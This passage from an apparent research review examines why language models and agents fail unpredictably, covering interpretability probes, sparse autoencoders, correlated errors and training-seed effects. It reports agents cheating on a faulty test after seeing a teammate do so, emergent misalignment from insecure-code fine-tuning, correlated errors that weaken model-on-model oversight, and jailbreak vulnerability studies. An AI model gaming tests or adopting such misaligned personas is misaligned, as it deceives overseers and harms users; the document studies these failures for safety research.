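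The agent studies point to a competing explanation for why longer runs are more erratic. Rahman and colleagues classified each mistake as either new or the result of an earlier one. New mistakes made up 58% of the total in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third. The cause could therefore be that early errors have more time to spread in a long run, even if the agent never loses track of a fact.

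Vaid's results also cast doubt on using a reminder to test for lost context. In one experiment, 54 of 84 agents cheated when they could see a teammate's cheat, but only 18 of 84 did after an honest teammate posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule. By the proposal's logic, these agents had lost track of the rule. But every agent's instructions included the rule, and the warning may have worked by counteracting the teammate's example. A reminder can prevent a failure that forgetting did not cause. The handwritten sentences that had little effect in Macar and colleagues' experiments suggest that an unsuccessful reminder doesn't rule out forgetting either.

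The category of wrong values is just as hard to isolate. Several of the agents that Pandya and colleagues studied recognised a conflict and continued anyway, but the cause could be poor problem-solving rather than a bad aim. The three categories are a useful list of things to try when replaying a failed run, but there is no evidence yet about how common each one is.

### Mistakes that different models share

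Different models often make the same mistakes, which suggests that these mistakes are not purely bad luck in one run. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and usually ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

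Part of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. An error in the answer key would also make good models appear to fail on the same question. Both causes repeat from run to run, but they are not necessarily faults the models share.

Two accurate models will also agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with the measure

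κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is how often two models agree and c_exp is how often they would agree if they were independent but equally accurate. Suppose two models each get half of a set of four-option questions right. By chance, they would both be right 25% of the time and pick the same wrong option another 8%, so c_exp is 0.33. If they actually agree 60% of the time, κ is 0.4. Among 130 open models, κ rose with ability, and harder questions explained little of the increase. This weakens any arrangement that relies on one model to catch another's mistakes.

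Newer studies also find that different models tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different companies judged which of two answers was better. Their errors had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models all got the same 16 of 480 questions wrong, far more than the correlations between pairs of models would suggest.

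Repeated runs let us compare the overlap between different models' errors with the variation within one model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers small models that made rough numerical estimates. When the same model answered the same questions twice, the correlation between its errors was 0.91, so only about a tenth of the variation came from the individual run. The correlation between different models was 0.59. On this kind of task, much of the error came from the question and from what the models had learned before the run.

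### The claim that disorder is inherent

Liu (2026), in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, argues that many agent failures have no particular cause. On this view, agents become more disordered the longer they operate, because language is imprecise, sampling varies, and information gets lost whenever agents pass messages or store memories. Liu combines losses in communication, accuracy and memory into a measure of disorder, S, and proposes the law S(t) = S_0 e^(αt), where t is the number of rounds of interaction. With the estimated α of 0.0046, disorder doubles about every 150 rounds. Liu works for a company and offers the company's monitoring system as the remedy.

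The law cannot be right as written, because an exponential grows without limit and S, a weighted average of three quantities between 0 and 1, can never exceed 1. Liu also gives two very different values of α for unprotected agents, 0.0046 in the text and 0.040 in a chart. At 0.040, disorder would double every 17 rounds.

Most of Liu's more than 40,000 trials did not follow agents over long periods, so they are weaker evidence of decline over time than their number suggests. Some measured how much information survived when one agent passed a message to another. Others had several programs write to the same file at once, which corrupts data in ordinary software too. When some programs read the file while others wrote to it, corruption fell from 34% with two programs to 7% with ten, although Liu's theory predicts that more complex systems do worse. The main evidence of decline over time is a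 record of about 200 sessions in which agents' compliance with rules dropped from 94% to 61%, and Liu gives few details about it.

Liu also argues that failures which recur under identical conditions cannot be bugs, but recurrence is what one would expect from a bug. In the message tests, a protocol that made the receiving agent confirm what it had received raised the share of preserved information from 85–96% to 100%, which suggests that the loss had a specific, fixable cause.

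Sampling makes some variation unavoidable, and errors can spread through a run. But under Liu's law, disorder only accumulates unless something outside the agent stops it. The software agents in Rahman and colleagues' study usually overlooked their first mistake, yet they solved 72% of the tasks where this happened, using only ordinary error messages and test results.

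## Can looking inside the network explain failures that look arbitrary?

Restarting a run from the middle can show which token settled an answer, but not why the competing tokens were nearly tied. That reason lies in the activations, the internal numbers that produced the tokens' scores. Anyone with a model's weights can record them exactly. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, each of the 32 layers outputs 4,096 activations, or over 130,000 for every token. Interpreting them is hard because a single activation rarely corresponds to anything recognisable.

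### Four ways to look inside

A probe is a simple formula that reads one piece of information from the activations. To build one that detects wrong answers, researchers run the model on thousands of questions, record the activations h at a chosen layer and token, and note whether each answer was right. They then find the weights w and the constant b that best separate the two groups in the formula

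p(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

and test it on questions they held back. If a network had only two activations, with h = (1, 0.5), w = (2, −1) and b = 0, the sum would be 1.5 and the estimated chance of a wrong answer would be 82%.

A probe can find information that has no effect on the answer. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), probes recovered both the digit that a model was about to give and the correct one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), when a model chose the wrong answer from about 50 candidates, a probe on the last layer still identified the right one 73.9% of the time.

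A sparse autoencoder splits activations into features without anyone deciding in advance what to look for. It is a small network that turns the activations x into a much longer list f and then rebuilds x from that list:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here σ sets small values to zero. Training reduces the rebuilding error ‖x − x̂‖² but also penalises active entries in f, so only a few, often around 50, are active at once. Each entry is a feature with its own direction in the activations. Suppose x = (1.2, 1.6). The autoencoder could describe this as 1.2 along the first axis and 1.6 along the second, or as 2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The penalty favours the single direction because it needs one active feature instead of two. Researchers then name each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

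Attribution graphs trace how features lead to a particular output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first trained a stand-in for the parts of a model that process each token separately, using features instead of the original neurons. For a single prompt, they froze the attention step at its values in the original model and added correction terms so that the stand-in's output matched the original's exactly. With those parts frozen, the effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activity multiplied by a fixed weight. They drew these effects as a network of arrows and removed the minor ones, which typically left a tenth of the features and 80% of the explained behaviour.

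In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce the answer, Austin.

A graph describes the stand-in, so researchers have to check it by intervening on the real model. They can strengthen a feature by adding a multiple of its direction d to the activations x, or remove it with x′ = x − (x · d)d, where d has length 1. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, the model answered Sacramento.

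### What an explanation has to survive

A proposed cause of a failure should help predict failures that weren't used to find it. Changing the cause should change the outcome, while an equally large change to something unrelated should not. This comparison is needed because a large enough change in any direction disrupts a network. The proposed cause should also account for the failures better than simpler explanations, such as a hard question or a long prompt.

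In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) measured how coherently a model connects the concepts in its context, and found a correlation of −0.863 between this coherence and the rate of invented answers. They infer that the failures are predictable consequences of weak internal connections. But obscure topics could lower the coherence and raise the error rate separately. Ruling that out would require changing the coherence directly and checking whether the error rate changes.

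### Tokens with hardly any training

In 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins published a blog post about strings that made OpenAI's models respond with nonsense. When a user asked a model to repeat one of them, the Reddit username "SolidGoldMagikarp", the model returned an unrelated word. The failure looked absurd because the model could repeat almost any other string.

The likely explanation is that developers built the tokenizer from different text than they later used to train the network. A tokenizer is the fixed list of words and word pieces into which a program splits text. A username that appears thousands of times in the tokenizer's text can get its own token but hardly appear in the training text. The token's weights then barely change from their starting values, so the network receives nearly arbitrary numbers whenever the token appears.

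Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used this explanation to build an automatic search for tokens whose weights resemble those of unused tokens, then tested the candidates by prompting the model. The search found such tokens in many models, so the explanation predicts new failures without requiring anyone to interpret the activations. It is the most complete explanation among the four cases here, probably because the cause is a simple gap in the training data that anyone can look for in the weights.

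### Why 9.11 seemed larger than 9.8

In 2024, many language models answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. Transluce, a research group that builds tools for inspecting models, studied this mistake in Llama 3.1 8B with a tool that relied on written descriptions of every neuron in the model. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released these descriptions in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. Another model of the same size wrote them, and on automated measures they were about as good as a human expert's.

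The neurons that contributed to the wrong answer included some associated with the attacks of 11 September and with Bible verses. This suggested that the digits had activated concepts unrelated to arithmetic, such as verse numbering, in which 9:11 comes after 9:8. When Transluce suppressed the interfering neurons, the model could compare the numbers correctly.

A comment under the post *Introducing Transluce* describes a similar repair. Llama had answered that "berry" contains no letter r. The user found that neurons for currency and Indian cities were active, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees, and suppressed them. The model then correctly counted two.

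The rupee story is based on one answer to one question. The user did not report suppressing an equal number of unrelated neurons for comparison, and an unstable wrong answer may change after almost any disturbance. The error in the number comparison may instead come from the many software version numbers in training text, where 9.11 does come after 9.8. An investigator could distinguish the two explanations by testing pairs such as 23.11 and 23.8, which look like version numbers but have no particular connection to September or to a famous verse.

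### Invented facts about familiar names

When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of their own group, it declined, saying that it had no reliable information. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a better-known researcher, it named a famous article that he did not write. From the answers alone, it is hard to tell why the model admitted ignorance in one case and made something up in the other.

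Lindsey and colleagues traced whether the model answers or declines to a group of "can't answer" features that is active by default in any conversation between a user and the assistant. Unfamiliar names make the group more active, while features for well-known people and answerable questions suppress it. Michael Jordan's name suppresses the group, so the model answers "Basketball" when asked for his sport. The model declines to answer for Michael Batkin, an invented name that doesn't suppress the group.

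According to this explanation, the Karpathy mistake happens because the name is familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, even though the model cannot recall a paper. To test this, the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features, which made the model say that Batkin played a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Weakening these features enough in the Karpathy prompt made the model decline to name a paper.

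Other interventions did not go as the researchers expected. Switching on the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and the researchers had to change features by much more than they normally vary to get interesting effects. They conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. The forum post *Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports a related test on a small open model. Adding Jordan's features at double strength to the Batkin prompt raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top answer. This is limited support for the mechanism, because features specific to Jordan may make "basketball" more likely directly, whether or not they suppress a default refusal.

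*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* offers a different explanation, that models invent facts when a frequent but false association outweighs a true one. Karpathy's name often appears near famous articles on deep learning, so a model that wrongly credits him with one would fit this explanation. It is compatible with the explanation from Lindsey and colleagues, which concerns why the model answered at all rather than why it gave that particular answer. Their explanation also implies that inventions should be most common for people whose names appear often in the training text with few facts attached. They illustrate it with only a handful of names, and it would take a test on a large set of names to show how many invented facts it accounts for.

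### Bad code and misaligned personas

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a model could turn broadly harmful after fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. Afterwards it sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in answer to unrelated questions, an effect they named emergent misalignment. The effect appeared in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a wider set of 48. It largely disappeared when the same code was requested for a security course.

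Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o and compared the features' activity before and after fine-tuning. From the 1,000 that increased most, they selected the ten that most strongly controlled the misconduct when added or subtracted. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and several others on sarcasm. Adding the strongest feature to the original GPT-4o produced misconduct, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed the misconduct. In their view, a model learns many kinds of character from its original training text. They suggest that strengthening a villainous one helps the model predict the bad advice in the fine-tuning examples, but also affects its answers on every other subject.

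The feature's activity rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, while the misconduct score on ordinary tests was still zero. Misconduct appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The change in the feature's activity also separated every misaligned model the researchers examined from every aligned one.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open models. Adding a single feature to aligned models produced misconduct in up to 62% of their answers, and steering misaligned models in the opposite direction reduced misconduct to nearly its original rate. The paper also traced the features to web documents about villains and domination.

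*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) identified a small group of persona directions in Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misconduct from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing the same number of random directions, as a control, changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced misconduct in up to 45.4% of answers.

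But removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the zero may partly mean that the fine-tuning failed. Nadaf tested only one model, and its answers did not show the contrast that Betley and colleagues had reported between training on insecure code and training on the same code presented as teaching material. Insecure code raised misconduct from zero to between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers, but the teaching version raised it to between 4.5% and 8.0%. Editing the weights after fine-tuning also failed to remove the tendency.

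*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes instead that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters distinct and stable. The paper suggests testing this by training a model on harmful data while forcing it to preserve those distinctions. If the model still misbehaved, a shift towards villainous characters would be enough to explain the misconduct.

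Wang and colleagues point out that their case was easy. They already knew what misconduct to look for, had questions that elicited it, and compared two versions of a model separated by only a short period of training. Their method found the main features when they used only the fine-tuning examples, but they had not tested whether it could identify which features were harmful without a measure of the harm.

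### Do activations show that an answer is wrong?

Researchers often report a probe's accuracy as an AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested four small models on ten sets of questions to find where in an answer the signs of an error are strongest. A probe worked best on the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On three representative sets and two of the models, probes at that position scored 0.83 to 0.95, compared with 0.53 to 0.89 for the lowest token score within the answer, a simple measure of the model's uncertainty.

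They also sorted errors by their pattern across repeated answers to the same question, for example separating a mistake the model makes every time from one it makes occasionally among many others. Other probes could predict the type of error. Activations therefore carry some information about whether a model's errors on a question will be consistent or scattered, which Hägele and colleagues could measure only by running the model many times.

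Orgad and colleagues found that probes trained on one set of questions worked on another only when both sets required similar skills, such as recalling facts. Otherwise the probes did no better than methods based on the model's output scores. The researchers conclude that models have several separate signals of truthfulness rather than a universal one.

Later results mostly agree. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), no detector tested beat chance on unfamiliar data, and simple probes often beat the most elaborate methods on familiar data. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which probes trained on one set of questions scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on another, so some ranked right answers as riskier than wrong ones. New probes trained on the second set scored 0.99. The signal was present in both sets,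 but in almost unrelated directions. Training on several sets improved results on new ones by 23 to 42 percentage points in three of the models.

A probe that transfers well from one task to another may not transfer well in the other direction. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a probe trained on a language-reasoning task scored 0.934 on trivia questions, but a probe trained on trivia scored only 0.587 on the reasoning task. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found good transfer in both directions between school and olympiad mathematics problems. Transfer also varied by model in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), where probes for a Llama model kept about four-fifths of their advantage over guessing when they moved between three sets of questions, while probes for a Gemma and a Qwen model lost all of it.

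Flaws in the test data can also inflate a detector's score. Once *PARALLAX* (2026) had dealt with such flaws, five of the methods it examined fell to near chance. Two others still performed well, averaging about 0.88 across twelve models on one set of questions. The probabilities models gave their own words were almost useless, scoring 0.54 and 0.51, because a model often gives its false statements the same high probability as its true ones.

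Some of what a probe detects may not be specific to the model that made the error. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), probes trained on one model's answers also detected invented names in other models' answers. This makes the probes useful for checking text, but it also suggests that they respond mainly to signs of falsehood in the text and reveal little about why a particular model went wrong.

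### Can they show which run will fail?

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict, before a model wrote anything, whether it would solve mathematics and programming problems. The probe read the model's activations at the end of the prompt. For a small mathematics model, it scored 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a formula based on the words in the question and 0.61 for one based on its length. For a different model, length alone did better than the probe, 0.73 to 0.68. Prediction also became harder when a model reasoned for longer. Raising one OpenAI open-weight model's reasoning setting from low to high increased its accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0% but lowered the probe's score from 0.78 to 0.64. The researchers used the probe's estimates to choose a model for each question, which cut costs by up to 70% on one set of problems.

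A probe that reads activations at the end of the prompt cannot explain why the same request succeeds once and fails the next time. Those activations are the same in every run, apart from rounding differences, so the probe gives every run the same score. It can estimate how often the request will fail, but any sign of which runs will fail can appear only after the runs diverge.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, show how easily task difficulty and run-level failure get mixed up. Suppose an agent attempts two tasks ten times each, solving one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the runs and scores every attempt by its task's failure rate gets an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Within either task it gets 0.50, because all ten attempts receive the same score. In the large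 collections of agent runs they studied, more than 99.93% of the comparisons behind an AUROC were between different tasks or different models.

Early predictors, including probes on activations, scored 0.50 to 0.55 when comparing only runs of the same task by the same model. The signal grew later in the run and was stronger for weaker agents. Stopping unpromising runs early would have saved resources only if the predictors had scored about 0.84 to 0.93. Using estimated task difficulty to decide which tasks should get more attempts worked better.

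*Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that probes predicted an agent's eventual failure with a score of 0.86 after one round of a text game about crafting objects. In a simulated online shop, the score for one model rose from 0.59 after the first round to 0.90 after the third, while another model's stayed near chance in the early rounds. Unless the comparison holds the task fixed, these scores may largely reflect how hard each task was.

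The length of a run can mislead in the same way. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a detector that used activations scored 0.787, but 0.679 after the researchers removed the effect of length. It still did much better than a detector that used the text of the run, which fell to 0.543. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) notes that successful robot attempts tend to finish sooner, so most attempts still going late on are failures. A predictor can then look accurate by predicting failure for any attempt that runs long.

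The weak early signal does not prove that runs of the same task differ by chance. The activations may contain the information in a form that probes miss, or the outcome may depend on token choices not yet made. The 2026 study *Last Step Matters* offers some support for the second possibility. It found that an agent's uncertainty about its own output predicted failure only near the end of a run, because agents often abandon one line of search and start another. Restarting the same run many times from an early step would help distinguish these possibilities. If half the continuations succeed, no probe at that step can predict the outcome of a single continuation with more than 50% accuracy, whatever the activations contain.

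### What the features leave out

A sparse autoencoder does not rebuild the activations x exactly. The remainder, x − x̂, is not random, because the same activations always give the same remainder. The important question is whether it has a structure that researchers could learn to describe.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) measured how much of an autoencoder's remainder a linear formula can predict from the activations. Suppose an autoencoder has no feature for the second of two axes. It would turn (3, 2) into (3, 0) and (1, 5) into (1, 0), leaving remainders of (0, 2) and (0, 5). A linear formula predicts these perfectly from the original activations, so a predictable remainder is a sign of features that the autoencoder has not learned.

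In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, linear formulas could predict about half of what the autoencoders left unexplained and typically over 90% of the variation in its size. Larger autoencoders also mostly did poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones. These results would not be expected if the unexplained part had no pattern.

The other half is harder to describe. At a fixed number of active features, its size barely changed as autoencoders grew, so larger ones may not remove it. Autoencoders trained on this half reconstructed it less accurately and produced features that were harder to interpret. Leaving it out still worsened the model's predictions in proportion to its size. The researchers could shrink it by using the features of earlier layers, which suggests that some of it comes from identifiable steps in the computation.

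*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) uses autoencoders trained on a single subject area to explore the idea that much of the predictable part of what an autoencoder misses consists of features it had no room to learn. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* found that a sparse autoencoder's features predicted a robot's failure about as well as the full activations did, which suggests that what the autoencoder misses may sometimes matter little for failures. But that result covers one kind of model, and the missing part could still contain the cause of particular failures even if it adds little to a prediction.

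Gaps in an attribution graph can hide the mechanism completely. Ameisen and colleagues sent Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malicious software, with the letters and capitals scrambled, and it refused. Almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was unexplained remainder, so they could not trace the refusal's source. Arbitrary-looking failures are most likely on unusual inputs, and a stand-in model trained on ordinary text also works worst on them.

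None of these studies estimates what share of a model's failures it can explain. The nearest figure is from Lindsey and colleagues, whose graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Those prompts were not a sample of failures, and they published the cases where the method succeeded. Even in those cases, they captured only a small part of what the model was doing. In a smaller test model, the best stand-in chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, on prompts selected to exclude the easiest predictions. Ameisen and colleagues could predict the effect of an intervention reasonably well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later.

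Lindsey and colleagues conclude that finding a harmful mechanism this way can be informative, but that finding none would be only modest evidence that a model is safe, because the method could easily miss one.

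## How much of a model's behaviour is settled by chance during training?

A network's features and near-ties come from training, which is partly random. A company that trained the same design twice on the same text would get two different sets of weights. The two models would score almost the same on most tests but could fail on different requests.

### Where chance enters

Before training begins, a program sets the network's weights to random numbers, because units that started out identical would all learn the same thing. It then shuffles the training text and works through it in batches, adjusting every weight slightly after each batch in the direction that lowers the loss. The order of the text therefore affects how the weights change. Some developers also switch off randomly chosen units at each step, a technique called dropout. One number, the training seed, usually determines all these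 random choices. Even with the same seed, rounding can differ between training runs, just as it can between identical requests.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested these sources on a small network that sorts photographs into ten categories. For each source, they trained 100 networks, varying that source and holding the others fixed. The results hardly differed whether they redrew the initial weights, reshuffled the images or let the cuDNN library run in its faster, less repeatable mode. Accuracy averaged about 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.26 points, and any two networks disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of the test images. Two networks with unrelated errors would disagree on about 19%.

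They then looked for the smallest change that would have the same effect. They changed one weight by the smallest step that a 32-bit number allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three passes through the training images, the altered network scored 41% and the original 31%. Both ended at about 90%, but they were different networks. Over many runs, a change of around 10^(−10) in one weight produced nearly as much variation as all the other sources combined, including a new set of initial weights.

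Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed all the other noise to find out when this sensitivity occurs. They copied a network partway through training, disturbed the copy once, and trained both on the same data in the same order. At the end they mixed the two sets of weights in varying proportions and measured how far the loss rose between them:

barrier = max over α of [ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′)]

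Here θ and θ′ are the two sets of weights, ℓ is the loss and α runs from 0 to 1. If the barrier is zero, the networks are versions of the same solution. Disturbing a single weight at the start of training was enough to create a high barrier. The same disturbances had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through, and by the halfway point only very large ones mattered.

Summers and Dinneen had found that accuracy varied almost as much when they kept training deterministic for the first 50 of 500 passes. This is still compatible with the result from Kwok and colleagues, who disturbed the network once, whereas Summers and Dinneen's noise continued to the end of training. Even two versions of the same solution can answer individual questions differently.

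The comparison with chaos is also loose. The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, and longer initial training did not always make a model more stable. On two language tasks, a model was more sensitive to disturbances during fine-tuning after 2 million steps of general training than after 200,000.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

Developers can mostly ignore the random seed if they care only about average scores. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy was similar across seeds, and the models learned at about the same stages of training. Their individual answers were much less consistent. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between models, corrected for chance (κ), settled at about 0.5. If two models would match on a quarter of questions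 by luck, a κ of 0.5 means they match on about 63%.

Some training runs fail. Two of the ten largest models in that study had sudden loss spikes and finished well below the others. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), three of eight runs that differed only in initial weights and data order failed to converge. Their perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, was 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5, compared with 19.0 to 19.7 for the runs that converged. Developers notice failures like these because they show up in the average score.

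Differences on rare inputs are harder to notice. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much next-token probabilities differed between the PolyPythias runs. Between steps 256 and 2,000, the models' predictions grew less alike even though all the models were improving. The larger models' predictions later slowly became more alike, but the smallest models' never did. Predictions converged most on common words and grammatical words such as "the". On rare words, they differed more at the end of training than at the start, when all the models gave every token nearly equal probability.

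### What the training data leave open

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on data like the training data. Similarly, if we know only that x + y = 10, then (5, 5) and (9, 1) both fit, and measuring the sum again cannot tell us which is right, even though x − y is 0 in one case and 8 in the other. Misleading data is a different problem, because every run would pick up the same fault.

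"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes 50 copies of an image classifier, trained identically except for their initial weights. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated ones, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. Ten copies of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on images from familiar cameras. In 100 copies of a language model, the correlation between the model's associations of professions with women and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all 100 scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test.

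Newer studies find the same in larger systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six versions of a speech recogniser had error rates within 0.04 points of each other on familiar recordings but up to 8.57 points apart on another collection. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that a 35-billion-weight model left out the requested answer line in 3% to 41% of its responses, depending on which of three seeds was used in fine-tuning. The seed does not affect everything equally, though. All three versions always reasoned in Greek, as intended, and at about the same length.

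Chance can also distort comparisons between training methods. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a 3-billion-weight model's average score stayed between 54.0 and 54.5 over three seeds, but the apparent effect of a training technique on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. A test with only the first seed would have suggested that the technique did slight harm. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) gives a milder case, in which an unwanted rise in stereotyped answers appeared with all three seeds but was 2.2 times as large with one as with another.

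*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on safety behaviour. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. The researchers trained three models of a billion weights on each of 25 mixtures of text, then made two versions of each model by giving it the same safety training in different orders. They tried 3,212 jailbreaks 20 times each on all 150 resulting models and compared how often each prompt succeeded.

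Two models that shared their original training run were vulnerable to almost exactly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 after correction for sampling noise. The correlation was 0.811 for models trained on the same text with different seeds, only slightly above the 0.779 for models trained on different text. The training text had more effect on how often a model failed overall, accounting for about half of the variation between models, though with a wide margin of error. Knowing the training data therefore helps to predict a model's failure rate, but is little help in predicting which prompts will cause the failures. The automatic judge missed many refusals, but the difference between models that shared a training run and models that did not remained when two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand.

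The choice among equally good solutions need not be a fair lottery. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, draw on a theory of Bayesian learning in which the log-odds of a simple solution u over a complex one v, after n examples, are approximately

n(ℓ_v − ℓ_u) + (λ_v − λ_u) log n

where ℓ is a solution's loss and λ its complexity. If v has a loss 0.01 lower but a complexity 10 higher, the theory favours u until about 9,100 examples, even though u is less accurate. In their worrying case, u is a simplified version of what the developers wanted. Whether ordinary training follows this rule is still a hypothesis, but if it does, some seeds would share a fault because it is simple, and averaging over seeds would not remove it.

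### Sudden changes and hidden progress

Abilities that appear suddenly during training can also seem to arise by chance. A clear example is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, much later, suddenly learns to handle new ones.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right but nearly all the others wrong. After around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%.

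This is the network that had learned to turn addition into rotation. For each candidate answer c to the sum a + b, it computes approximately

score(c) = Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

for five values of k, here with equal weights for simplicity. At the right answer every cosine is 1, so the score is 5. For an answer that is off by one, the five cosines mostly cancel or turn negative and sum to about −2.

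Knowing this, the researchers could check how far the method had developed at any earlier point in training. They removed the five waves from the network's output and measured the loss on the training pairs, which rises once the network relies on the waves. They also measured the loss with everything except the waves removed, which falls as the waves become sufficient by themselves. For the first 1,400 passes the network only memorised. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 its ordinary scores hardly changed, but both measures showed the rotation method forming. The visible jump came afterwards, as weight decay, which constantly pulls all weights towards zero, removed the memorised answers. The jump occurred with all five seeds they plotted, so its suddenness was not an accident of one run.

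The researchers acknowledged a serious limit of their measures, which was that they needed the finished network to know which waves to look for and could not tell when the jump would come. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers still typically derive such measures from a completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training, and that grokking appears almost only on narrow, closed tasks. In language models, the evidence is for something similar but less dramatic. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) found that small models first mastered grammar examples whose key phrases they had seen word for word, and mastered the rest later. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports that grokking happens at different times for different parts of the data.

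### Is the jump in the model or in the metric?

Researchers had also reported abilities that were absent in small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from how the abilities were scored. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time succeeds on 0.1% of questions. At 80% per token it succeeds on 11%, at 90% on 35%, and at 99% on 90%. Accuracy per token improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When they gave partial credit instead, several well-known jumps became smooth curves. They also produced jumps in image models by choosing strict metrics.

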